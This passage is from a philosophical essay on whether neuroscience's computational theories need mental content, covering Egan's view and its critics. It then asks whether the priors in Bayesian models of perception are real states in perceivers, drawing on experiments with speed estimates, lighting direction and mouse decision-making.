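Egan does count mathematical contents, such as numbers, as part of the theory. Facchin (2024), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that these are as indeterminate as the contents they were meant to replace, such as flies and edges. If a device adds two numbers from 1 to 9, we can also match its states to American presidents, in the order they took office. The run we read as 7 + 9 = 16 then has Jackson and Harrison as inputs and Lincoln as output. Nothing in the device makes its states represent numbers rather than presidents.

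Facchin shows that placing a gate in a larger circuit need not settle what the gate's states represent. If we send the output of the AND/OR gate through an inverter, which turns high into low and low into high, the whole circuit computes "not both" on one reading and "neither" on the other. The inverter itself computes negation whether high or low counts as true, so we may know which function a device computes without knowing what its states represent.

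Facchin also suspects that Egan's account is circular. Egan seems to say that a device computes addition because its states represent numbers, and also that they represent numbers because the device computes addition.

Egan can break the circle by treating computation as prior to representation. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she calls the representation of arguments and values "a trivial consequence" of describing a system as computing a function. Shagrir reports that in her 2025 book Egan dismisses the odd interpretations as not explanatory, because mathematical content is meant to describe the causal organisation behind an ability. This reply handles the presidents example fairly well. To predict which president the device will output, we would have to number the presidents and add, so the presidents themselves contribute nothing to the explanation.

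But if that is the job, the numbers don't have to be contents. Orlandi notes that Egan compares mathematical descriptions to measurement. When we say that a stone has a mass of seven grams, we use a number to describe the stone, but the stone doesn't represent the number. Orlandi doubts that "mathematical content" should be called content. Egan could stop calling it that and still describe mechanisms by the functions they compute. She would mainly lose her reply to Chomsky that the internal structures in Marr's theory at least represent the arguments and values of functions. Facchin's argument makes that reply hard to defend.

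### Finding vehicles in a brain

The designer of a logic gate decides which voltages matter, but a neuroscientist has to find out which features of a cell's firing matter. Suppose a cell fires five times in each of two 100-millisecond periods, at even intervals in the first and in a quick burst in the second. If only the number of spikes matters to the rest of the brain, the same vehicle has occurred twice, but if their timing matters too, two different vehicles have occurred. We can't determine which is the case from the recording alone.

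In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* (January 2026), Mace and Roskies describe how researchers look for activity that correlates with an experimental variable, such as the start of a signal or a feature of the stimulus. The researchers provisionally take the activity to represent that variable and propose a computation. Then they revise the vehicle, the content and the computation together, and may move from counting spikes to timing them, or from single cells to whole populations. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too important in this process for Egan to leave it out of the theory. They predict that her view will collapse into either realism about content or pragmatism about vehicles as well.

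Egan (2026), in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, agrees that researchers need such variables but denies that the variables are contents. If a cell fires whenever the animal sees a tilted bar, that is a causal fact and belongs in the theory. Whether the cell represents the tilt is a further question. Her account, which treats content as a temporary placeholder, allows that a guess about content may lead researchers to the right cells, but this doesn't make content part of what the cells are. Egan adds that theorists want their theories to hold in other environments too, where the content that first guided them may not apply.

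Egan's reply relies on the distinction Francescotti drew against Burge, between how we find out about a state and what makes it the kind of state it is. The reply seems to succeed, because researchers could carry out the whole search that Mace and Roskies describe while saying "goes along with" instead of "represents". Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe the tissue in purely causal terms, but they think it is a mistake to base an account of science on that theory and ignore how scientists reach it. Egan's claim, however, is about what the theory has to contain, not what scientists have to think of while they construct it.

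### Two kinds of face cell

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) tries to refute Egan using her own criteria. He accepts that content belongs in a theory only if the theory uses it to classify states and a natural relation, rather than the theorist's convenience, determines it. He argues that the content in Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques meets both conditions.

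Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on pictures of 200 faces, such as points along the hairline. They then used a statistical method to find the combinations of landmarks that varied most from face to face. The first combination involved the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They kept 25 of these combinations as dimensions of shape. Another 25 dimensions described appearance apart from shape, including the texture and colour of the skin. Fifty numbers were then enough to describe a face, and software could generate new faces by choosing the numbers at random.

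While the monkeys looked at such faces, the researchers recorded how strongly individual cells responded. They summarized each cell's responses as an axis, a list of 50 weights showing how much each dimension affected its firing. On average, about six dimensions affected a cell. Each cell's response was close to the dot product of its axis and the face, which is found by multiplying each number that describes the face by the matching weight and adding the products.

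Here is a smaller example with two dimensions of shape followed by two of appearance. Let the face be (3, 1, 2, 4). A cell with the axis (2, 1, 0, 0) gives

(2 × 3) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 2) + (0 × 4) = 7

and a cell with the axis (0, 0, 2, 1) gives

(0 × 3) + (0 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 8

Both cells compute a dot product, but the first responds only to shape and the second only to appearance. In the monkeys, the shape cells were mostly in the middle of the face-processing region and the appearance cells mostly nearer the front, but each area had some of both types, so location doesn't define them. Chang and Tsao wrote that the fundamental difference between the areas lay in the axes the cells encoded, "not in the coding scheme". Because both types compute the same function, Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao classified the cells by content.

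But the two cells in the example do not compute the same function. One computes 2*s*₁ + *s*₂ and the other 2*a*₁ + *a*₂, where *s* stands for shape and *a* for appearance, and they give different outputs for the same face. "Dot product" names a family of functions, just as "adding a constant" covers both adding two and adding three. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights; only the cell's observed responses to features of faces do. This is true, but no mathematical principle determines that a cash register adds, either, and we find out which function any mechanism computes by observing it.

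The case does raise a different difficulty for Egan. If we listed the appearance numbers before the shape numbers, the shape cell's axis would become (0, 0, 2, 1), which is how we wrote the other cell's axis before. So to say which cell is which, we have to say what each number measures, and the numbers measure features of the face in the picture, not the signals that reach the cell from the rest of the brain. Marr's edge filter is easier for Egan, because we can state its function over the brightness values in an image and mention surfaces and shadows only later. Nobody has given a description of that kind for the face cells. Egan can still say that their firing varies with the shape of faces, since facts about what internal states vary with belong to the ecological component of the theory. The study therefore doesn't require Egan to include content in the theory, but it does show that a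 useful description of what cells compute may already mention the environment.

Heemskerk also tries to show that changing the content would change the system. He imagines that all faces become flat, like a mannequin's, but each gives off its own sound, and that the shape cells come to respond to these sounds. The monkeys would then either be unable to recognise faces or recognise them in a different way. But the cells in this story have new causes and perhaps new effects, so it isn't surprising that the system changes. The story therefore differs from the cases Burge's argument concerned, in which the content changes while everything in the body stays the same.

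### What the rest of the brain can decode

Heemskerk uses a distinction about decoding to argue that content doesn't depend on a theorist's convenience. Decoding means recovering a feature of the world from the neural activity it causes. An experimenter with good equipment may decode more from a cell than the rest of the brain can. Lee de-Wit and colleagues called the two viewpoints "experimenter-as-receiver" and "cortex-as-receiver", and complained that neuroscientists mostly adopt the first.

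Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second when an animal sees green and 100 times a second when it sees blue. An experimenter recording from the cell can tell which colour the animal is seeing. But suppose the cells it sends signals to respond to any rate above 50 exactly as they respond to 50. Then the animal cannot use this cell to tell green from blue. A study by Grootswagers and colleagues, which Heemskerk cites, suggests that experimenters can indeed decode information that the brain does not use. Only part of what the researchers could decode from brain activity was statistically related to people's behaviour.

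Chang and Tsao's best-known result has the same limitation. They used the activity of about 200 cells to reconstruct, with great accuracy, the faces that the monkeys had seen. This shows that the information is in the cells and that a simple method can extract it. Chang and Tsao think the brain probably uses the same method, but, as Heemskerk admits, this still needs testing.

Heemskerk proposes that a state can represent only what earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode. This rule does not depend on the theorist's interests, and it would exclude many of the contents a theorist might otherwise choose. The cell in the colour example, for instance, could not represent blue as opposed to green, however useful that description might be. The rule also excludes "face" as the content of the cells in Chang and Tsao's study. Chang and Tsao gave no exact definition of a face, and Heemskerk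 is happy to call that description a gloss.

But the rule doesn't always decide between distal and proximal contents. If a cell's firing varies with the arrangement of features on a face, it normally also varies with the arrangement of their images on the retina. Later stages receive the same firing whichever arrangement we say it represents. Heemskerk regards any remaining indeterminacy as harmless, provided that the possible descriptions pick out the same phenomenon. But a face and its image on the retina are different things, and one can change without the other, as when the face turns away or a picture replaces it. So the decoding test is good evidence about which differences a system can use, but it doesn't settle how distal the content is.

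### Content that explains success

Perhaps a theory of content doesn't have to settle such questions. Orlandi agrees with the philosopher William Ramsey that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's nerve cells represent, they may still represent something, and what they represent needn't depend entirely on our interests. Similarly, a hill's lack of an exact edge doesn't show that map-makers invented it. Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question by saying that the same kind of state could have had a different content in another system. An aneroid barometer, which measures air pressure, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. Whether states in two different systems are of the same kind may depend partly on what they do in those systems.

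These objections succeed against any argument that moves directly from indeterminate content to no content. Egan argues more carefully. She grants that causes and effects rule out most contents, but thinks the theorist's purposes have to decide among the rest. Orlandi's reply doesn't exclude that possibility or show that content explains anything.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea tries to show that causal facts can settle what a state represents, and that this content explains why behaviour succeeds or fails. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he answers Egan's criticisms with the example of a rat that sees food from one place in a maze and takes an efficient route to it. A cell in its brain fires when the rat is at that place. Suppose the firing also correlates with a small black dot on the floor there and with a certain arrangement of landmarks in view. The rat's behaviour has persisted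 because setting off in that direction *from that place* led to food in the past. Shea calls this kind of process, which may be learning or natural selection, stabilisation. The dot and the landmarks help explain the stabilisation only because they show where the rat is, so Shea says the cell represents the rat's location.

Shea treats the frog in the same way. The frog's habit of darting out its tongue has lasted because there was often a fly to swallow, and the fly's being small and black didn't help frogs survive. So the state that triggers the tongue represents a fly, or perhaps a nutritious flying object, since Shea admits that the causal facts may not determine which.

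Egan objects that this method conceals a choice among the many causes that contribute to an animal's success. In her view, Shea selects the ones that make the explanation easy to follow. Shea replies that causes do not depend on what we find easy to follow. Larger objects usually weigh more, but the scales tip because of their mass, not their volume, whatever anyone wants to explain.

Egan's second objection is that content then adds nothing to the explanation. Once we know which conditions in the world reliably correlate with the rat's internal states, we can explain how it gets to the food without calling any of those states representations. Shea answers that reliable correlations may explain how the rat produces a result, but not why that result counts as a success. The rat also reliably leaves footprints on its way, but nobody would call that a success. To explain why reaching the food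 is different, we need the history of stabilisation as well.

Facchin makes a related point about mathematical descriptions. If I miss a cup, saying that part of my brain miscalculated the square root of 75 doesn't help explain why, unless 75 is, for example, an estimate of the cup's distance. Egan can answer that the ecological component connects the number with distance. She could also add Shea's facts about learning and selection to that component without using the word "represents", but her theory would then contain everything that, for Shea, makes a state represent something. Calling the content a gloss would then be like describing how fast the molecules in a gas are moving and calling its temperature only a gloss.

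So Shea has a good answer to the charge that content explains nothing, provided that his account picks out the right content. That is less certain, because Heemskerk's rule gives a different result for much the same animal. Heemskerk says that flies may make a toad's feeding more likely to succeed although the toad can decode only little black dots. Shea would assign the fly as content because flies sustain the feeding behaviour, whereas Heemskerk would assign the dot because the toad's nervous system can't distinguish flies from other little black dots. Neither rule mentions the theorist's interests, but Egan can say that the choice between them depends on whether we want to explain why the behaviour exists or how the mechanism works. Refuting her requires a reason to prefer one rule that doesn't depend on such purposes.

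Even if Shea is right about content, it doesn't follow that systems represent environmental assumptions. On his account, a state carries information about a condition only if the condition is more probable when the state occurs. In Marr and Poggio's stereo network, a cell's activity can make it more probable that there is a mark at a certain depth. The inhibitory connections are there whatever the scene, so their presence carries no information about it. Shea writes that the structure of a computation "presupposes regularities in the world, but only implicitly", and that later processes cannot use what it presupposes. This description fits a built-in assumption well. The digital thermostat's stored number is different. Installers can set it to different values in different houses, so across houses its value can carry information about the walls. A realist about content can therefore say that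 the network represents depths but not the assumption that each point has only one.

### Are vehicles any more real than contents?

Other critics think Egan is too much of a realist about computation. Michael Kirchhoff, who wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), argues in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that the formula for Marr's edge filter can't be literally true of a nervous system. It treats the image as continuous and free of noise, and it requires infinite precision and a filter that extends over an infinite area. Physicists use the ideal gas law, which ignores forces between molecules, without believing real gases have no such forces. Kirchhoff thinks we should likewise use the filter formula as a model without believing nerve cells compute it. He concludes that we must give up realism about vehicles as well as realism about content.

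The infinite area makes little practical difference. The filter's weights never stay at zero, but at 4σ from the centre, where σ is the amount of blur, they are only about a quarter of one per cent of the central weight. A cell that ignored everything farther away would give almost the same results. Egan replies that the formula is approximately true, and that we can mean an approximate description literally. She adds that laptops are noisy too, so Kirchhoff's argument would imply that they don't compute either. Maley makes the same objection in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*. Kirchhoff answers that his argument concerns the use of mathematical models in biology and does not depend on what we say about laptops.

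Idealisation alone is therefore a weak objection to Egan, since approximate descriptions are common throughout science. Kirchhoff makes a better point in the discussion after his reply, where he says that a system doesn't compute a function merely because we can interpret it as doing so. Egan asks what more computing a function could require than a causal organisation that fits it, and says that "we can't somehow force the mathematics into the world". But the AND/OR gate has a causal organisation that fits two functions. Egan can be a realist about the gate and its voltages, but to say that it computes one function rather than the other, she also has to mention what it is connected to.

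Mace and Roskies describe Mazviita Chirimuuta as a pragmatist about both vehicles and contents. In her comment on Egan's book, *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Chirimuuta raises a different worry, about what would follow if Egan were right. Scientific explanations of the kind Egan describes mention only causes from the start, so the absence of representation from them is not a discovery and gives us no reason to doubt that people represent things. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan (2026) says she isn't asking anyone to choose between science and our ordinary understanding of one another. If so, a complete theory of the frog's visual system could leave out content without implying that the frog represents nothing.

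## Do perceivers hold the priors that Bayesian models give them?

In the theories of Marr, Poggio and Ullman, each assumption about the world is built into a rule or a pattern of connections, where it can be hard to find. Many vision scientists now write Bayesian models, in which the assumption has its own term, the *prior*. This is the probability the model gives to each state of the world before taking the current evidence into account. If such a model predicts what people see, something in their brains may correspond to the prior, but the prediction alone doesn't establish this.

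### Bayes' rule and slow motion

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis:

p(h | e) = p(e | h) × p(h) / p(e)

In perception, h is a hypothesis about the scene and e is the sensory evidence. The prior is p(h). The *likelihood*, p(e | h), is the probability of this evidence if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior*, p(h | e), is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The remaining term, p(e), is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

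Orlandi's *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* illustrates the rule with a picture of shaded discs. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Both would produce the same image, so the likelihoods are equal and only the prior can favour one of them. If bumps and dents are equally common, but light comes from above nine times out of ten, the posterior for a bump is 0.9. If we turn the picture upside down, the same calculation favours a dent, and people do tend to see dents.

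The rule also works for quantities such as speed. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla (2025) cites as a leading example a model that Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson published in 2002. Its prior favours slow speeds, because objects usually move fairly slowly. The model explains several illusions, including one in which a faint pattern seems to move more slowly than a bold one.

To see how, let the prior be a bell curve centred on a speed of 0, with a spread (standard deviation) of 10. Suppose the visual system measures a speed of 10, and that its measurement errors also follow a bell curve, with spread s. The posterior is then a third bell curve, whose peak gives the best estimate:

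estimate = measurement × 10² / (10² + s²)

A bold pattern gives a fairly precise measurement. If s is 5, the estimate is 10 × 100/125 = 8. A faint pattern gives a noisier measurement, and if s is 10, the estimate falls to 10 × 100/200 = 5. The measured speed is the same in both cases, but the prior has more influence when the measurement is less reliable.

### The same estimates without a prior

A second system could contain no probabilities and multiply the measured speed by 0.8 when the pattern's contrast is high and by 0.5 when it is low. It would give 8 and 5 for a measurement of 10, and 16 and 10 for a measurement of 20, just as the Bayesian system does. The two always agree because, with this prior and this kind of noise, the Bayesian estimate is a fixed fraction of the measurement at each contrast. To cover other contrasts, the second system only needs a multiplier that rises smoothly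 with contrast.

So an experimenter who records only estimates in this task can't tell which system produced them. Internally, the Bayesian system has one state for how widely speeds vary in the world and another for how noisy the measurement is, and it computes the gain from both, while the second system has only the gain. Nobody could recover the two spreads from a gain of 0.8, because a prior with a spread of 20 and noise of 10 also gives 0.8.

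Both systems estimate speed well only in a world where most things move slowly, so slowness is a condition of success for both. The second system's gains are also a built-in assumption, much like the thermostat's shifted dial. Only the Bayesian system has a state that could be a represented assumption. So when a Bayesian model fits people's estimates of speed, the fit is evidence that perception is suited to a slow world, but it doesn't show whether perceivers represent an assumption of slowness or just have one built in.

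### A state, a bias or a tool?

Rescorla defends realism about priors, the view that a Bayesian model's success is a good reason to think that the mind contains states that assign probabilities to hypotheses and cause what we perceive. A group of cells could encode a whole bell curve over speeds through its mean and spread, so realists needn't suppose that the brain lists the probability of every speed, which would be impossible, as there are infinitely many. In one scheme that Rescorla describes, the mean is the average of the cells' preferred speeds, weighted by how many spikes each cell fires. If cells that prefer speeds of 5, 10 and 15 fire two, six and two times, the mean is (10 + 60 + 30)/10 = 10. Doubling all three counts would leave the mean at 10 but halve the variance, the square of the spread.

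The main argument that perceivers do hold these priors is the one scientific realists give for subatomic particles, that a theory that explains a lot is probably at least roughly true. Rescorla's favourite case is a 2018 study by Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues of people steering towards a target in virtual reality. People tend to travel too far, and the usual explanation was that the brain loses some of the distance as it adds it up. Another explanation is that people have a prior for slow movement, so they underestimate their speed and think they have farther to go. When the researchers thinned out the visual texture that shows a traveller's speed, people overshot even more. The slow-movement explanation predicts this, because a prior should matter more when evidence is poor, whereas the older explanation predicted no change.

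This is good evidence against the older theory, but a gain that falls as the visual evidence gets worse would predict the same result. Rescorla can point out that the Bayesian model also explains why people stop short of very distant targets. Their uncertainty about their position grows as they travel, until stopping early is the best choice. A theory based on gains would need a further adjustment to explain this.

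The philosopher Ned Block objects that a system can behave as Bayesian theory recommends without containing any probabilities. He cites an experiment in which researchers divided the roots of pea plants between two pots. Both pots had the same average level of nutrients, but in one the level varied. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. A gambler who maximised expected benefit might choose the same way, but a pea plant has no nervous system to represent the odds. Rescorla answers that nobody has offered a Bayesian model of root growth that makes precise predictions, let alone one that unifies many findings. He argues that an alternative to a successful model deserves attention only when someone has worked it out in comparable detail.

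That demand is fair, and the gain rule meets it for the simple speed task. Rescorla might reply that we only thought of gains of 0.8 and 0.5 because we got them from the Bayesian calculation. But the calculation can explain why a system has these gains without describing anything inside it. If evolution or learning favours accurate estimates, it will tend to produce gains that suit the speeds and noise an animal meets.

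Rescorla also argues from how people's estimates change when their surroundings do. In a 2011 experiment by Petzschner and Glasauer, people moved along a straight path in virtual reality and then tried to travel the same distance again. Each session used distances from a short, medium or long range, and people's answers were biased towards the session's average. Rescorla's explanation is that they updated a prior over distances. A system without a prior could perhaps learn new responses from rewards, but the participants got no feedback except in a few practice trials.

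The result counts against a fixed gain, and against one that changes only in response to rewards, but it doesn't require a probability distribution. A system could keep a running average of recent distances and mix it into each new estimate. If it gave the average a weight of 0.2, it would treat a path of 10 metres as 9.4 metres in a session with an average of 7, and as 10.6 metres in a session with an average of 13. Such a system needs no feedback and no measure of probability. Its running average does keep track of the usual distance, and if other processes could use that average, it would be a represented assumption. The experiment therefore supports more than a wired-in bias, but it doesn't establish a full prior.

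Rescorla also uses Bayesian models against Egan, who holds that they only specify a mathematical function. The same bell curve could describe a prior over sizes or distances, and the numbers in a prior over speeds change if we switch from metres per second to feet per second, although the perceiver's prior does not. Rescorla concludes that the psychologically real prior assigns probabilities to speeds, not to numbers. An estimate of "5" does explain nothing until we know the units, but the gain in our example is a ratio, so it is 0.8 in any units. Egan could say that the mechanism computes this function, and that the fact that its input varies with speed belongs to the ecological component of the theory.

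Orlandi accepts that Bayesian models may describe vision well, but thinks priors are biases in how the visual system works, not representations. For Orlandi, a representation guides action, can be false, and is partly independent of what is in front of the perceiver, as a map or a GPS display is. A system can also act as if it is reasoning without actually reasoning. For example, researchers have made Bayesian models of retinal cells in salamanders and rabbits, but nobody thinks these cells weigh hypotheses.

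Orlandi also doubts that priors do the job theorists introduced them to do. If an image has infinitely many possible causes, something must first narrow these down to a few, such as a bump and a dent. A general preference for light from above can't do this, so the incoming signal must. Orlandi asks why a signal that can reduce infinitely many possible causes to two couldn't reduce them to one. Orlandi recommends explaining perception by features of the world instead. Researchers who measure large collections of photographs have found that neighbouring edge fragments with similar orientations usually belong to one contour. In Orlandi's view, we see continuous contours because this regularity exists, not because we know about it.

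But a regularity outside the head can't affect what someone sees unless something inside fits it. An animal suited to a world lit from below would get the same image from the shaded disc as we do but would presumably see a dent, so the difference must be in its visual system. Orlandi's account allows for this because it includes biases, and such a bias is a built-in assumption. The retinal cells show that a Bayesian model can fit a system that represents nothing about probabilities, but other systems it fits may represent them.

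Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain*, take a more cautious position. For them, Bayesian models are at present tools for predicting and organising data about what people do in perceptual tasks. They examine an experiment by Ernst and Banks (2002), which many scientists cite as the best evidence that the brain is Bayesian. People judged which of two ridges was taller by touch, by sight, or by both, and the researchers added four different amounts of noise to the visual display. From the results for each sense alone, they predicted how precise people would be with both. If the spread of errors is 3 millimetres for sight and 4 for touch, for example, the best possible combination has a variance of

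(9 × 16) / (9 + 16) = 5.76

and so a spread of 2.4 millimetres, smaller than that of either sense alone. People's performance was very close to the predictions.

Ernst and Banks assumed a flat prior, which treats every height as equally likely beforehand. Their result concerns how people weigh two sources of evidence, and doesn't support the idea that perceivers hold informative priors such as "most things move slowly". Colombo and Seriès add that modellers usually choose the prior, and how heavily to penalise each kind of error, to keep the mathematics simple. They also describe an observer devised by Maloney and Mamassian that performs as well as possible by looking up responses in a table it has learned through rewards. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, go further and complain that theorists can adjust priors to fit whatever data they get.

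On the tool view, "people assume that things move slowly" is a description the theorist adds, at least for now. Colombo and Seriès don't claim to know that the brain lacks priors, and they would change their minds if models correctly predicted features of the neural mechanisms as well as behaviour. Their criticism is strongest against a model fitted to a single task, and weaker when researchers measure a prior in one task and use it unchanged to predict behaviour in another.

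### Changing the light

The assumption that light comes from above is easier to study this way than most assumptions, because experimenters can change the light or turn the viewer. *Where is the light?* (2009) estimated each observer's prior from their judgements of shaded figures. The priors differed between observers, but each gave some probability to every direction and peaked above and to the left.

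In 1970 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger reported that chickens reared in cages lit from below still responded to shading as if light came from above. This is good evidence that chickens don't have to learn the assumption, and it fits the idea of an evolved bias. But *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* argues that discussions of this assumption confuse whether experience can change it with whether it depends on internally represented knowledge about lighting. Hershberger's experiment bears mainly on the first question. An unlearned assumption can still be represented, as it would be if the digital thermostat left the factory with 1.0 already in its memory, before anyone had measured a wall.

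People can revise their assumption that light comes from above, as Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) found in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*. They let people touch objects as well as see them, and arranged it so that the shapes they felt implied light from an unusual direction. People's judgements of shape from shading soon shifted to match. Their judgements of lightness (how pale a surface is) also shifted, which the researchers took to show that the new prior had carried over to a different task.

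This carry-over is the most interesting result because use by several processes was one of the four tests for whether an assumption belongs to a system. If judgements of shape and lightness depended on separate biases, retraining one should have left the other alone. So the experiment is evidence that perceivers represent an assumption about the direction of light. But the carry-over could also occur without any shared state about light. How pale a surface looks depends partly on which way it seems to face, so the process that judges lightness may take perceived shape as input. Training that changed only the bias in seeing shape would then change lightness judgements too.

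Later studies disagree about how much is shared. *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows* found that people matching shadows to objects also favour light from above left, and suggests that shading and shadows draw on one assumption. But two separate processes could have acquired the same preference from the same sunlit world, so a similar bias in both tasks is weaker evidence of a shared assumption than a bias that shifts in both when experimenters retrain people on one. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* tested the same two abilities as the retraining study and, as its title indicates, favoured separate processes. That would support two built-in assumptions over a single represented one, and would make it more plausible that the retraining carried over through perceived shape.

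Long experience also seems to matter. *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity* reports that experts who work with aerial photographs lit from below had a weaker preference for light from above than novices did, and that some experts preferred light from below. The groups were small, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Like the retraining by touch, this finding shows that the assumption can change, which is compatible with either an adjustable bias or a stored value.

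Two other experiments make it harder to treat the assumption as a simple preference for discs that are bright at the top of the retina. In *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, observers looked at printed pictures under a real lamp. With the lamp overhead, every answer fitted the assumption that light comes from above. With the lamp below the pictures, only 48 per cent did, and six of the 14 observers answered as if the lamp were lighting the scene in the picture. Perhaps their visual systems represented where the lamp was and used that instead of the usual assumption. But the lamp may simply have changed the image by lighting the grain of the paper.

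Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff (2018), in *Gravity-dependent change in the 'light-from-above' prior*, used a robot arm to tilt seven men into different positions while they judged whether shaded discs were bumps or dents. The preferred direction of light changed with the observer's orientation to gravity, so the visual system must combine the shading with some signal about which way is up. This supports the view that some state represents the vertical. It is still open whether any state also represents that light comes from above, because the visual system could be wired to link "up" with "bright" without representing that link.

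### Changing the prior or the noise alone

Speed priors are adjustable too. Rescorla cites an experiment by Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2011) in which exposure to fast-moving stimuli changed how people perceived motion, as expected if their prior for slow speeds had shifted. But a system with gains could also respond to faster stimuli by raising its gains, so the change alone is evidence only for an adjustable built-in assumption. In a review of learned expectations, Seriès and Seitz list how quickly priors change among the open questions.

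In a reaching experiment, Körding and Wolpert (2004) hid people's fingers from view and briefly showed them a false position halfway through each reach. The size of the error varied from trial to trial, following a bell curve for some people and forming two clusters for others. People learned which pattern applied to them and used it to correct their movements. A single gain can't produce the best responses to two clusters, because the correction should pull towards whichever cluster is nearer. A look-up table still could, if people had enough practice to fill it in.

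To rule out lookup tables, Maloney and Mamassian proposed *transfer criteria* in 2009. As Colombo and Seriès explain it, experimenters train people on two tasks with different priors, noise and penalties for errors, then test them on new combinations of these. People who have learned each element separately should do well almost at once, while people who have only learned what to do in each task will need more practice.

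We can build such a test from the speed example. Suppose blue dots move at speeds with a spread of 10, and red dots at speeds with a spread of 20. People practise with blue dots at high contrast, where the noise has a spread of 5, and with red dots at low contrast, where it is 10. The best gain is the same in both tasks, since 100/125 and 400/500 are both 0.8. Then we swap the contrasts:

| Dots | Contrast | Spread of speeds | Noise | Best gain |
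|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (practised) | high | 10 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Red (practised) | low | 20 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Blue (new) | low | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Red (new) | high | 20 | 5 | 0.94 |

For each colour, only the noise has changed. Observers who had learned a gain for each task would have no reason to stop using 0.8. Those who had learned how the speeds of blue dots vary, and who had a separate measure of how unreliable a faint pattern is, could work out 0.5 without practice. We could also keep the contrast fixed and change the colour, to see whether observers switch priors in the same way.

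Success would be about as strong as behavioural evidence can be that the perceiver represents the assumption, since a single state would then contribute to several tasks and combine with other states in the right way. In 2012, Colombo and Seriès found few experiments of this kind, but named the retraining of the light-from-above prior as an exception. In that experiment, the prior carried over to a new task but wasn't combined with new levels of noise. Failure would be harder to interpret, because people may learn a separate prior for each task, as several researchers suspect. Someone could then hold a real prior for blue dots in one game and not use it in the next.

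### Looking for priors in the brain

If priors are real states, neuroscientists should be able to find them. In *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics*, Hansem Sohn and colleagues (2019) trained monkeys to reproduce time intervals from either a short range (480 to 800 milliseconds) or a long one (800 to 1,200 milliseconds). The monkeys' responses were biased towards the middle of the current range, so when they reproduced the 800-millisecond interval, which is in both ranges, their responses were shorter in the short range and longer in the long one.

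While a monkey timed an interval, the joint activity of cells in its frontal cortex followed what one can picture as a curved path. The curve brought the ends of the range of intervals closer to the middle, so the time read from it was biased much like the Bayesian estimate. On this account, experience has shaped the path and the bias comes from following it, with no separate group of cells storing the prior for a later calculation. This is close to a built-in assumption, although the monkeys could also switch between ranges, which requires some state that selects the right path.

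The largest search for priors so far, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert et al., 2025), analysed recordings from 139 mice, covering 242 brain regions. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The patch appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time for 20 to 100 trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning. On some trials the patch had zero contrast, so the mouse could only guess from earlier trials. The mice were right on 58.7 per cent of these zero-contrast trials. An observer that calculated the odds perfectly from earlier trials, and then chose each side with the probability it had calculated, would have been right on 61.1 per cent.

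Findling and colleagues calculated the odds that a perfect observer would have assigned on every trial, and tried to recover them from brain activity in the half-second that ended just before the patch appeared. Both the odds and the recordings drift slowly and can match by chance, so they repeated the analysis with 1,000 artificial sequences of trials that the mouse had never experienced. They could recover the real odds significantly better than the artificial ones in 73 regions, about 30 per cent. A stricter analysis, which included a second kind of recording, left 24 per cent. The regions ranged from early visual areas to those that control movement.

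As we saw with face cells, an experimenter may decode information that the animal doesn't use. Here there is some evidence that the mice use it. When the patch had zero contrast, the decoded odds predicted which way the mouse would turn, and the link almost vanished when the patch was easy to see. The recordings might just reflect posture or eye position, since a mouse may lean or look towards the side where it expects the patch. The researchers could predict the odds from video of the animals' bodies in 65 of 171 sessions. But after they subtracted the part of the odds that posture predicted, they could still decode the rest from the brain. In the early visual areas, they could also decode what was left after subtracting the part that eye position predicted.

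These controls cover only the movements that the video analysis detected. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, used video to predict the activity of more than 50,000 cells in mice making decisions, and found movement-related activity across much of the brain. Not every study finds prior information so widely. Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, trained mice to distinguish tones when one response earned more than the other. Cells in the medial prefrontal cortex reflected the expected reward, while the researchers could decode the sound from the auditory cortex regardless of those expectations. The tasks differ, since a mouse may expect a larger reward on the left without thinking the left-hand sound more likely.

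The more serious question is what the mouse's "prior" is about. Findling and colleagues compared several models of behaviour, and the best one calculated the odds from a weighted average of the mouse's own recent choices, not from where the patch had been. Each choice counted a little over a sixth less than the one after it. After an error, a mouse could in principle work out that the patch had been on the other side and adjust its expectations. In this model, the error instead pushes the mouse further towards the side it wrongly chose. Mice did perform worse after errors, and the odds decoded from their brains showed the same pattern.

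This method is a good shortcut, lowering the mouse's accuracy by only about 2 per cent. But it also means the same state could represent "the patch is probably on the right" or "I have mostly been turning right". Findling and colleagues argue that a mere habit of repeating movements would have shifted choices equally at every contrast. That is true if the habit sometimes replaces the decision, but a habit that adds a small bias to the visual evidence will, like a prior, matter most when the evidence is weak. Findling and colleagues also say that the signal could be called motor preparation or attention, and that the important point is that it predicts the mouse's choices and depends on the last five or six of them.

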